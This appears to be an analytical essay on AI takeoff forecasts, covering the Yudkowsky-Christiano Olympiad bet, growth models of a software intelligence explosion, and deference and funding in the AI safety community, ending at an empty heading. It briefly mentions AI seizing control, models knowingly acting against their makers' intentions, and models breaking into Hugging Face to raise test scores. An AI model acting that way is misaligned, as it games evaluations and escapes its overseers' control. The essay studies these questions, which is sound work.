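In the discussion around the 2021 conversations, Christiano gave slow takeoff a 70% chance. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, guessed that Yudkowsky would put it far below 30%, because it requires the economy to absorb AI quickly and the world to survive long enough for output to double. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of the AI 2027 scenario, gave slow takeoff 30% but objected to measuring takeoff by economic output at all, because an AI could become able to seize control before economic statistics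 changed much.

Christiano's test does very well on the first two questions, since he published it in advance and either doubling could come first. But the result may arrive too late to help anyone decide what to do. World growth in 2026 was still about 3%, so neither doubling had occurred. Meanwhile, some people called the fast progress in AI the early stage of a slow takeoff, while Kokotajlo thought it made a fast one more likely, because superintelligence might now arrive before weaker systems had time to double the economy.

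### Looking for a bet

In the 2021 conversations, Yudkowsky, Christiano and several other researchers spent much of their time looking for predictions on which their views differed. In October Yudkowsky noted a small point in Christiano's favour. Two weeks later he said that EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games from very little play, would falsify Christiano's view of current AI if the reported results were true.

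Yudkowsky also cited AlphaGo as a surprise, recalling that expert forecasters had given it a 20% chance against Lee Sedol. A reader found forecasts of 65% on one site and 64% on another just before the match. Yudkowsky may have had a different source in mind, but if the reader was right, AlphaGo's win was much less surprising than he remembered. Judging a theory by how well it handles surprises requires a record of what people expected at the time.

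Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble agreeing on a bet because many of their differences concerned the last stage of AI development. Yudkowsky suggested some events that he thought were more likely if Christiano was right, such as a developer spending $10 trillion to train a single model, or the world economy doubling within four years before the world ended. In the comments under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano offered a 25% chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045, as long as automation was the cause. But Yudkowsky could win that bet early only if the end of the world looked close, and by then winning would be of little use to him. They settled for a bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

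### The Olympiad bet

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, published in February 2022, Christiano set out the terms of a bet with Yudkowsky about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). In this yearly contest, high-school students have four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems worth seven points each. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, under the contest's time limits. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave less than a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and included a rule for choosing that problem. Yudkowsky gave no number for this.

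They bet no money, and Christiano proposed keeping score in bits, where one bit means that one forecaster gave twice as much probability as the other to what happened. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one bit, since his 16% was twice Christiano's 8%. If none did, Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit, since his 92% was only slightly more than Yudkowsky's 84%. Christiano initially said that a win for Yudkowsky should double the weight people gave to Yudkowsky's opinions relative to his own. A reader objected that this was far too much for a question neither had studied closely, and Christiano mostly agreed.

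He also said that if an AI won gold, his probability of AI transforming the world by 2040 might rise from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. Since he gave gold only an 8% chance, these estimates imply that his probability of a hard takeoff should fall to about 28% if no AI won. He said he would change his mind somewhat less if an AI won gold in only some years and still could not solve the hardest problems.

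At the 2024 International Math Olympiad, a Google DeepMind system scored 28 points out of 42, enough for silver, but took longer than the rules allow. On 12 July 2025, a few days before the next contest, traders on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* gave gold a 45% chance. Christiano had said there that he would accept proofs in ordinary language as well as formal ones, but would not accept a company making a hundred attempts and reporting the best. He also wrote that public progress in AI mathematics had been "near the 90th percentile" of what he had expected.

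That month both Google and OpenAI announced systems that had solved five of the six problems. Each scored 35, the threshold for gold. Official IMO coordinators graded Google's answers, while OpenAI chose three former medallists to grade its own. According to a comment under the original post, the market resolved to yes and Christiano confirmed the result. Yudkowsky does not seem to have published an assessment.

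He won the bet on gold, but the details of the result support his view less strongly. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), a commentary on the announcements, points out that Christiano had mainly doubted that an AI could solve the hardest problem, and neither system solved it. The third problem, normally one of the two hardest, was unusually easy that year, and more than 15% of the human contestants solved it. The research organisation Epoch AI argued in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved, which would make the gold partly luck.

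That reading predates the result. *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, a forum discussion, quotes a forecast from before the contest that gave DeepMind's specialised system, AlphaProof, a 70% chance of gold. The forecast attributed almost all of that chance to the possibility that the year's problems would suit the system, and said that such a win would mean little.

OpenAI, however, described its winning entry as a general-purpose language model that wrote its proofs in ordinary language without tools. None of the winning systems was a specialised prover like AlphaProof. Christiano had mainly worried that a traditional theorem prover would get lucky, so the method was more surprising than the win. One participant in the forum discussion replied that OpenAI's claim of generality was hard to assess, because the company had not said what it trained the model on and because proofs are easier to check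 than most real work.

The bet is this period's best evidence on the first two questions, because both men gave probabilities beforehand and either could have lost. It is weaker evidence about takeoff. Both thought gold unlikely, and Christiano had warned that the result would reveal little about whether progress is continuous, because few people had invested in theorem proving and there was hardly any trend to extend. The result is modest evidence, one bit, that Yudkowsky judged the pace of AI better, but it is little help in judging whether an AI will rewrite itself into a superintelligence.

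It is unclear whether Christiano raised his probabilities as promised, but by July 2025 many people in the AI safety community had moved further than he had said he would. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, some gave transformative AI a 40% chance by 2029, eleven years sooner than the date in his promise. The same commentary reproduces forecasters' median date for an AI winning gold, which was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later and 2026 by July 2024. Their first estimate was far too late, but they revised it quickly.

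### Understanding values and caring about them

Language models raised another question about the older arguments. From 2007 onwards, Yudkowsky and his colleagues had stressed how hard it is to say what people want. In one of his examples, a man asks a wish-granting machine to get his mother out of a burning building. The machine blows up the building and throws her clear, because he asked only for her to be away from the building. To make the wish safe, he would have to add that she should be alive, unhurt, and everything else he cares about.

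GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, can easily identify what is wrong with the machine's answer. That October, the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett argued on LessWrong that this should make MIRI more optimistic. He said MIRI had treated *specifying* human values, in a form that developers could use, as a large part of the problem. Developers can now describe an outcome to a model, ask whether people would approve, and use the answers to train another system. Barnett reasoned that if this part is easier than MIRI expected, the whole problem should look easier too. He did not claim that MIRI had expected AI to misunderstand people forever, or that a model which understands human values must share them.

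Yudkowsky and Bensinger replied that Barnett had misread the older arguments. They said they had always expected a superintelligence to know what people wanted, and that the difficulty was making it act on that knowledge. A machine could predict that its makers would be horrified by an action and take it anyway, just as a person can understand a religion without believing in it.

This reply predates GPT-4. Bensinger published the essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care" in 2013, and Bostrom wrote in 2014 that an AI told to make people happy might understand what its programmers meant and still pursue the goal they had actually given it. So critics are wrong to say that MIRI predicted AI would never understand human values.

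Barnett's narrower point still holds. Bostrom had warned that developers could not wait until an AI was intelligent enough to understand their intentions, because by then it might resist attempts to change its goals. Language models, however, came to understand a good deal about people's intentions while developers could still retrain them easily. That removes one reason for expecting the problem to be so hard, and MIRI should have given this evidence some weight.

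Barnett compared GPT-4's judgement with an ordinary person's. How much weight that comparison deserves depends on whether a model's judgement holds up when a powerful system searches for plans that the model will approve. Suppose the system considers a million bad plans and ten good ones, and the model approves all the good plans but also, by mistake, one bad plan in 10,000. It then approves 110 plans, of which 100 are bad. A judge with this error rate would look excellent in ordinary use but be dangerous here. A person who had to judge a million plans would make mistakes too, so the comparison shows that the model is about as good as a human judge, but not that a human judge would be good enough for this task.

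Both sides give little evidence on the third question, whether confidence changed. MIRI had never said how much of the difficulty of alignment lay in specifying values and how much in making an AI care about them. Without those numbers, Yudkowsky could say that nothing important had changed, and Barnett could say that a great deal had. Barnett changed his own estimate of the difficulty, while Yudkowsky and Bensinger only clarified what the old claim had meant.

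Their clarification at least implies a testable prediction: as AI systems get better at understanding what people want, some will still knowingly do something else when their training has rewarded it. The models that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 to raise their test scores may be an example, if they could tell that their makers would object. It would be evidence against the prediction if a long run of increasingly capable systems never behaved this way, even when they had the chance and no reason to think anyone was watching.

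## The intelligence explosion as a growth model

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom modeled takeoff speed, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows, as "optimization power" divided by "recalcitrance". Optimization power is the design effort applied to the system, weighted by quality, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. Once an AI contributes to its own design, design effort rises with its intelligence, so takeoff will be fast unless resistance rises too.

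Intelligence has no agreed unit, and observers see only the rate of progress, which the model treats as effort divided by difficulty. Steady progress could come from constant effort on a problem that stays equally hard, or from fast-growing effort on a problem that keeps getting harder. Bostrom had to choose between these readings in his own numerical example. According to Harris's summary of David Thorstad's critique, he assumed that roughly constant design effort had doubled the capacity of computer systems every 18 months. If the machine then supplies more and more of the effort, growth becomes hyperbolic, meaning that it reaches infinity on a finite date. In Bostrom's model, as Thorstad reports it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

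But effort had not been constant. Economists estimate that between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold, and the industry kept Moore's law going only by spending far more on research.

### An equation with a measurable parameter

The economist Charles Jones published a growth model in 1995 that treats effort and difficulty separately. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software. Let A be software efficiency, so that A doubles when a program needs half as much computing to do the same job, and let R be research effort. Then:

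growth rate of A = constant × R^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how the speed of progress changes when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. It is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work and above 1 if they help one another enough. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same effort produces.

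So far people have supplied most of the research effort. If AI systems did all of it on a fixed stock of chips, doubling software efficiency would let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R would grow in proportion to A. Replacing R with A gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises with A if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller.

The ratio λ/β, usually written r, therefore decides the outcome. Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, defines r in measurable terms, as the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last. If it is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If it is below 1, efficiency keeps rising but each doubling takes longer. David Chalmers had assumed a value high enough for an intelligence explosion in his proportionality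 thesis.

Two cases with β = 1 show the difference. If λ is 1.2, the growth rate is proportional to A^0.2, so it rises by about 15% with every doubling of A, and each doubling takes about 87% as long as the one before. The doubling times therefore have a finite sum, about 7.7 times the length of the first. If the first doubling takes four months, ten doublings, or a thousandfold gain, take just under two years, and A reaches infinity after about two years and seven months.

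If λ is 0.7, each doubling takes about 23% longer than the last. If the first doubling again takes four months, the thousandfold gain takes about ten years, and efficiency never becomes infinite.

Nobody expects software efficiency to reach the infinity in the equation. A program needs some computation to do anything, so its efficiency cannot double forever, and improvements must become harder to find than the equation allows as software nears that limit. Training a new model also takes time, which would have to keep shrinking for the doublings to keep getting faster. A value of r above 1 therefore describes a burst of growth whose size depends on how far software is from its limits when the burst starts.

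Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, guess that software could still improve by between six and sixteen factors of ten after AI systems can do all AI research. The top of that range is ten billion times the bottom. In a comment on the paper, one author said the figures came from asking people for their guesses and called them "especially speculative".

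They also separate r from the initial speed-up that automation would bring before any feedback. An r below 1 rules out a runaway loop, but the initial speed-up could still produce a year of very fast progress. Suppose software efficiency has been doubling every five months, and automation makes the next doubling take half a month. Even with λ at 0.7, efficiency doubles nine times in the first year, which would have taken nearly four years at the old rate. A blog post, *Unbundling the intelligence explosion*, reports a similar result from a technical note on the Alignment Forum, in which r is 0.7 and the first year after full automation still brings 3.5 years of progress.

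### Estimates of r

Erdil and colleagues had their best data for Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers have improved continually since 2013. They measured research effort by the number of tests contributors ran each day, and converted gains in playing strength into savings in computing. They then found the values of λ and β that made the recorded history most probable, allowing for random jumps such as the one in 2020, when Stockfish adopted a neural network. They estimated r at about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could easily be 1.

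A quicker method is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. For Stockfish that gives 55% divided by 23%, or 2.4, nearly three times the careful estimate. The shortcut works only if efficiency and effort have both been growing exponentially for long enough to settle into a stable relationship.

For four other kinds of software, the researchers knew only the average rate of progress over a period of years. They measured effort by counting the people who published on each subject. They started with a very broad range of possible values and used that one average rate to narrow it.

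| Software | Years | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish (chess) | 2013–2024 | 0.83 | about 0.6 to 1.1, from the standard error |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (allocating resources under constraints) | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

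Only the range for SAT solvers lies wholly above 1. The ranges also understate the uncertainty, because they leave out the possibility that the equation is wrong or that counting authors is a poor measure of effort. Erdil and colleagues warn that researchers in these fields may have had more computing power for experiments each year. If so, some of the progress attributed to researchers came from chips, and r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips.

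Davidson and his co-authors think the loop is more likely to speed up progress. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) conclude from the evidence on AI algorithms that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden built that judgement into a simulation in which progress accelerates after automation about 60% of the time. They estimate about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years would. These figures do not independently support the earlier estimates, since both papers rely heavily on 2024 work led by Besiroglu.

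In 2026 the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas were more sceptical. According to Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, they compared AI progress with research spending and found that progress had accelerated, but that each further unit cost more. They also estimated a model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely but does not rule one out, because ideas get harder to find whenever β is above zero, and an explosion requires only that β be smaller than λ.

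### Experiments need chips

The simple model assumes that an AI researcher needs only a chip to run on. But AI research consists largely of training models to see what works. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

Suppose research effort depends equally on thinking and on experiments, so that doubling both doubles it and doubling only one raises it by 41%. If better software multiplies the thinking while the number of experiments stays fixed, the effective λ halves. An r of 1.2 then becomes 0.6, which is too low for an explosion.

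The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion, expects an automated researcher to do about 50 times as much work in a week as a human one. On a project where people spend a third of the time waiting for training runs, making everything else 50 times faster would speed up the whole project less than threefold. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, gets a similar result from a simulation in which a program makes discoveries by testing hypotheses. A more intelligent program chooses better hypotheses but cannot test them any faster. When each test took 100 units of time, even a program that always made the best available choice needed 902 units to finish, compared with 9.4 when a test took one unit. The delay follows from the assumption that intelligence never shortens a test. Luuk's argument is mainly about inventions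 in the physical world, and he accepts that it is weaker where all the work is digital.

AI researchers can shorten their tests. A more efficient training method also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so researchers can run more experiments on the same chips. If the number of experiments rises as fast as software efficiency, r returns to 1.2. Eth and Davidson think such workarounds could keep the loop running.

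The workaround depends on whether small experiments show what will work in large models. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that such experiments often don't. By one estimate, better algorithms have reduced the computing needed for training by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 for the largest. Some of the best ideas may therefore help only at a scale that a company with a fixed stock of chips could not reach. But companies may have found ideas that suit large models because they kept buying chips, and would find different ones if they had to stop.

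Measuring how easily extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power would settle this. Two of Cunningham's co-authors, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, tried to estimate it in 2025 from changes in the relative prices of research labor and computing power, and the paper calls their findings inconclusive. The objection could be decisive, but nobody knows yet how strong it is.

### Thorstad's challenge

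Thorstad's 2024 paper is the fullest philosophical attack on the growth assumptions. He grants that AI may approach human intelligence, and argues only that nobody has given sufficient reason to expect explosive growth afterwards. He starts from the view that such growth is improbable, because it would have to continue while intelligence rose by several orders of magnitude, and fast growth usually levels off. For example, a 1960 model of world population fitted a hyperbolic curve to the historical figures and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

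His main evidence is that ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Rich countries increased spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. He also cites Moore's law.

That last example supports his opponents' case more than his own. If chip capacity doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it doubled about 21 times. Research effort must have risen about eighteenfold, or just over four doublings, to offset the fall in productivity. Dividing 21 by just over four gives an r of about 5. The shortcut may greatly overestimate r here, as it did for Stockfish, and chipmakers also benefited from advances in other industries. Still, an eighteenfold fall in research productivity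 is compatible with an r well above 1.

The figures also explain why doubling times had not shortened as more people designed computers, a question Robin Hanson raised in 1998. Hanson took this as evidence against an explosion, but in Jones's model, effort that grows at a steady rate produces steady doubling times whatever the value of r. Acceleration would begin only when effort started to grow in step with the chips.

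A commenter under Harris's summary argued that standard growth models can produce hyperbolic growth despite strong diminishing returns, provided that AI can do most economically useful work and that higher output pays for more AI. A defender of the paper replied that it never called diminishing returns decisive, that they were one of five reasons for doubt, and that proponents of the singularity still needed to give a strong argument. The defender also distinguished *accelerated* growth, a jump to a higher rate, from *accelerating* growth, in which the rate keeps rising, and said the singularity requires the second. Davidson and Houlden make the same distinction between the initial speed-up and r.

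Thorstad's reply about the burden of proof was fair to the arguments he was answering. He shows that Chalmers established at most that a gain in intelligence sometimes brings a proportionate gain in design ability, while the argument needs this to hold at every stage. Bostrom's calculation depended on the mistake about constant effort. The estimates of r are better evidence than either argument, and given those estimates, an explosion is considerably more plausible than Thorstad suggests, though far from established.

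The growth model doesn't answer another of his objections, because r describes software efficiency, not intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, and nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In areas such as chess, Go and weather prediction, exponential gains in hardware have produced only linear gains in performance.

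Cunningham and colleagues provide a way to quantify this for current AI. They use Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score, and estimate how it relates to computing power. On their figures, a thousandfold gain in efficiency, or about ten doublings, would add about 45 points. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. An explosion that stopped after ten doublings would produce a gain nearly three times as large. That would be a very large change to absorb in two years, but the score alone is not enough to determine whether it would amount to superintelligence.

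### Is the loop strong enough yet?

All of this concerns a future in which AI does all AI research. In September 2026, Cunningham of METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, and eight other economists asked whether the loop could already sustain itself with people still involved. They avoid the phrase "recursive self-improvement" because some people use it for any feedback and others only for full automation. They instead use "self-sustaining acceleration" to mean that AI progress keeps speeding up even if companies stop adding people and chips.

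Their condition multiplies three quantities, and the loop sustains itself if the product is above 1.

1. The first is r. Software efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have staff and computing power at the leading companies, which gives an r of about 1.

2. The second is how much AI capabilities rise when software becomes more efficient. From past models, they estimate that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index.

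3. The third is how much each additional point on the index raises research effort. They had almost no direct evidence for this, so they worked out what it would have to be. The answer was about 15% per point.

For a rough comparison, they used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. If this gain built up over the 16 points since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it comes to about 9% per point. They think the engineers very probably overestimated it, so the true figure may be lower. On these numbers, the loop is only a little over half as strong as it would need to be.

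The conclusion depends heavily on the first quantity. The paper also lists an estimate that software efficiency, counting every stage of development, improves tenfold each year. With that figure and the same growth in research inputs, r would be about 2.1, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough. If efficiency grew only 2.5-fold a year, the threshold would be about 18%. Research inputs may also be growing faster than the paper assumes, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Faster input growth would lower r and raise the threshold.

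Cunningham and Whitfill called the calibration "very loose" in an earlier note on their work (METR, 2026) and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The gain per point has probably been rising, because early language models did not help researchers and recent ones clearly do. The paper's conclusion of "not yet" is therefore weak evidence about the next few years.

The paper gives several reasons why an acceleration might start and then fade. AI may improve some parts of the training process and leave others as bottlenecks. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. For example, if the code that runs on a chip already gets 50% of the possible performance, nobody can do more than double it. In one METR experiment, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first but made little further progress after spending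 a few thousand dollars, while human experts kept finding more at roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain. The agents' curve came from a single run, so this evidence is suggestive at best. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts this kind of friction everywhere, with more repetition and waste as companies add agents, and progress closer to a straight line than to an exponential.

Progress could also accelerate only in software, as Chalmers acknowledged, because AI systems learn fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making code run faster.

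A wider feedback loop might compensate for a weak one in software. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth*, include the money that AI earns, which pays for more research and more chips. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and just 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Basil Halperin co-wrote both this paper and Cunningham's. The two results are compatible because Cunningham and colleagues ask what today's partly automated research can sustain, while the simulation assumes the automation and calculates its effects.

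### What would count against an explosion

A commenter on Harris's summary asked what evidence, short of an actual intelligence explosion, would satisfy Thorstad. The growth model suggests an answer that also applies to believers.

The clearest test would be whether software efficiency doubles faster or slower over time once AI systems have taken over AI research. With β at 1, the fourth doubling should take about two-thirds as long as the first if λ is 1.2, and nearly twice as long if λ is 0.7. If the doublings kept getting longer while the supply of chips stayed fixed, there would be no software explosion. Companies will probably keep buying chips, however, so anyone running the test would have to subtract the progress that came from the added chips.

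People can look for evidence before then. Believers should lower their confidence if software efficiency, corrected for computing power, improves no faster than before even as AI does a growing share of the research. The same applies if each new model adds less to research productivity than the one before it, or if experiments show that extra researchers achieve little without extra chips. Sceptics should change their minds if the gain per point passes the threshold and stays above it, especially on a definition they accepted beforehand. In November 2026, METR made a first attempt to measure AI's effect on research at Anthropic.

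Most of the necessary data belongs to the companies. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures on how much any of them spends on running AI for its own research. They suggest randomly varying research teams' staff and computing power, which would be expensive, or simply asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

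## Deference, recruitment and money in the AI safety community

A community of careful, honest people can hold on to a mistaken forecast if people join because they already accept the argument for AI risk, newcomers trust a few well-known figures, funders pay for work on dangers that seem near, and doubters gradually leave. The same things would happen if the forecast were right, so finding them does not show that it is false.

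In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed, who studies technology and society, and her colleagues examined how the community sustains itself. They studied its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and concluded that recruitment and research reinforce each other. In their opening example, a student joins a campus group that reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models, and reads the community's safety papers in the evenings.

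Ahmed and her colleagues chose to describe one community and not to examine others in depth, so their study can't show whether AI safety is more closed than, say, economics. Economics students also read what their teachers assign and find jobs through people they know.

### Who joins

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with people in the field, acknowledges that every interviewee already accepted, at least to some extent, that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Agreement among such people is very weak evidence that the claim is true. If a thousand students hear the argument and only those who accept it join the group, everyone in the group will believe it, whether twenty joined or five hundred. The share of listeners whom the argument convinced would be more useful, but hardly anyone records it.

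The best data on recruitment come from a funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). In 2023 it surveyed 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and asked them to name the four most important influences on their careers. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, written by one of its grantmakers, 25% named a university group and 20% named 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. Another 12% named conferences run by effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Sixty percent named something the grantmaker's own team was funding.

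The same grantmaker collected career stories, and not everyone in them arrived convinced. One researcher had decided in high school that human-level AI would come in his lifetime. Another thought superintelligence would be frightening but too distant to affect him, then joined a reading group at Harvard and grew more worried as language models improved. He made most of his close friends there, so it is hard to tell how much of his growing worry came from the models and how much from his friends.

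The grantmaker also finds that events can lead people to change careers even when the events aren't especially good, perhaps because they make people consider a change seriously. This is useful to know if the cause is right, but it also suggests that the strength of the arguments is only part of why people change careers.

This evidence comes from a funder evaluating its own grants, and the respondents were mostly people for whom recruitment had worked, not those who attended the same groups and left. The survey also asked about careers, and people can change jobs without changing their beliefs about AI. Still, it shows that recruitment is deliberate and effective. Some members joke about recruitment. *Why field builders need more skin in the game* refers to the "pyramid scheme" argument, in which a person multiplies their impact by recruiting others like themselves, and points out that if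 everyone did so, nobody would do the work.

### Deference and Garfinkel's audit

Deferring to people who know more is usually sensible, but it makes agreement look like stronger evidence than it is. Suppose you give an argument a 10% chance of being right, and a competent judge is twice as likely to accept it if it is right as if it is wrong. If three judges accept it independently, your estimate should rise to about 47%. If one judge accepts it and the others follow, it should rise only to about 18%, however many followers there are.

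In the 2023 survey, 11% of respondents listed Yudkowsky's writing among their main influences, 5% listed the philosopher William MacAskill's, and 4% each listed Bostrom's and Toby Ord's. No single author dominated the responses, but university groups hand out the same few books, so a person who credited a group may hold the belief because of an author they didn't name.

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel worried that newcomers were becoming more frightened than the arguments justified, sometimes by deferring to people who were themselves deferring. Yudkowsky had recently begun to say in public that misaligned AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel listed six examples of what he saw as Yudkowsky's overconfidence. Two are the early forecasts about nanotechnology and about building AI, which had plainly failed. The third is the forecast, made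 in the debate with Hanson, that a small team's program would take off with little computing power.

Garfinkel's next two examples concern Yudkowsky's arguments. Garfinkel says that Yudkowsky recalled giving human extinction from AI a probability of around 50% by the early 2010s, when the case for it still had large gaps and relied heavily on a sudden takeoff. Later Yudkowsky relied on "coherence arguments" that advanced AI will pursue goals in a dangerous way. These are based on a theorem that an agent whose choices satisfy certain rules of consistency acts as if it were maximising a single score. Critics replied that the theorem implies little about how an AI would behave, because almost any behaviour maximises some score. Garfinkel's last example is that Yudkowsky had never, to Garfinkel's knowledge, publicly taken this mixed record into account.

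He concluded that people should not defer to Yudkowsky on the size of the risk *more* than to other smart people who have spent a long time on the subject. He still thought the arguments deserved study and that the risk might deserve more attention than any other threat to humanity's survival.

The audit is good evidence that Yudkowsky has made dramatic mistakes with great confidence. It doesn't show how often he was right, because Garfinkel deliberately chose bad predictions. Garfinkel said that a balanced review would make Yudkowsky look better, and that there was about a 50% chance he would eventually want to correct something in the post. The examples about arguments count against Yudkowsky only if one agrees with the critics in those disputes.

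Some people who replied agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident but argued that readers could correct for this and still learn from his reasons. If his probabilities are twice as high as they should be, a reader can halve them, much as an investor might value an analyst who spots neglected companies but always overvalues them. This helps in deciding which ideas to examine, but it is less useful for deciding how worried to be, which was Garfinkel's question, because nobody knows the right correction. Garfinkel later wrote that in a second version he would either drop his overall claim about how much people should defer or defend it more explicitly.

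People who came to worry about AI from outside the community are better evidence that the worry is justified than people the community trained. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 over fears about AI's future. Five years earlier, he was among the prominent researchers who said human-level AI was nowhere near. No campus group recruited him, and he had a reputation to lose. Even so, Hinton attributes the difference between optimists and pessimists largely to temperament, and has described himself as "mildly depressed".

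### Who pays

The grantmaking team that ran the survey gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Many people in AI safety hold jobs that would be harder to fund if the danger seemed a century away. In July 2019 Jessica Taylor, who had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in her essay "The AI Timelines Scam" that such incentives distort forecasts. In her view, a system can mislead people regardless of what its members consciously intend, and she did not mean that forecasters were knowingly lying.

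Taylor reasoned from incentives and illustrated the argument with hostile replies on Twitter to Gary Marcus, a critic of deep learning. She also thought secrecy made matters worse, because nobody can check the claims of a researcher who says the reasons for expecting AI soon are too dangerous to publish. As a partial remedy, one reader proposed that researchers publish their probability and state roughly how much of it rests on reasons that must stay private.

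Other readers objected that Taylor could have made the same argument about a bias toward long timelines. In 2019 most AI researchers favoured long timelines, and those who remembered earlier busts feared that hype would make the field lose funding. Taylor accepted that this pressure existed too. After a researcher complained that she had quoted their tweet without its context, she added a note. She also said that she would have written a very different essay, or none, if she had found the technical case for short timelines convincing. The essay therefore explains why people might believe in short timelines to readers who already think that belief is false, but it doesn't measure how strongly money influenced anyone's forecast.

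Six years later, a participant who had been wary of the hype wrote that they had been "way too bearish" about AI's practical impact, and that AI's boosters had been right about the direction in 2019. The boosters had an incentive to exaggerate, but by this account they were still closer to the truth than their critics.

Funders also backed this work before they thought AI was close. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) said human-level AI might be more than fifty years away and cited an estimate that gave an 8% chance of it by 2036. Effective altruists argued that a small chance of an enormous disaster justified the expense. The funding therefore depends less on short timelines than Taylor's argument implies, but it is also unlikely to stop when forecasts change. If a 10% chance is enough to justify a programme, a forecaster whose estimate falls from 40% to 20% will still support it.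 An outsider who sees the same people doing the same work may conclude that nothing could change their minds, even though their estimate has halved.

Ahmed also told Hendrix (2024), in the interview *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she saw no custom in AI safety of disclosing who paid for research, which readers of tobacco research expect. The Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, paid for some computer scientists to take a term off teaching, and they saw it as an ordinary grant. She and her colleagues had also found forum posts advising people to play down a project's links to effective altruism. These examples from an interview don't show how common the practice is. Her broader charge, in *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, is that the community keeps generating the urgency that sustains it. One test would be whether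 members' timelines lengthen when progress slows.

### Who leaves

Yudkowsky himself described the loss of doubters in his essay on evaporative cooling, although the 1954 flood cult is now a questionable example of it. Some people did leave, including the philosopher Émile Torres, who told Hendrix about spending ten years in the movement, much of it on AI safety, before becoming one of its harshest critics.

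Nobody seems to have followed a group of members long enough to learn how many leave, or whether those who leave had more doubts than those who stay. Doubters also have reasons to stay. Ahmed has often met people wearing effective-altruist merchandise who tell her, "I don't agree with all the ideas, but I really like the community."

Doubters can also move within the field. *aog's Shortform* distinguishes a cluster around LessWrong and MIRI, which expects disaster and wants to pause or stop AI development, from one around Redwood Research, METR and Anthropic, which works on practical safety techniques. A researcher who stops believing that disaster is nearly certain can move from the first to the second and keep a career in AI safety. Such moves might make each cluster more uniform without narrowing the range of opinion in the community as a whole.

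### The comparison with religion

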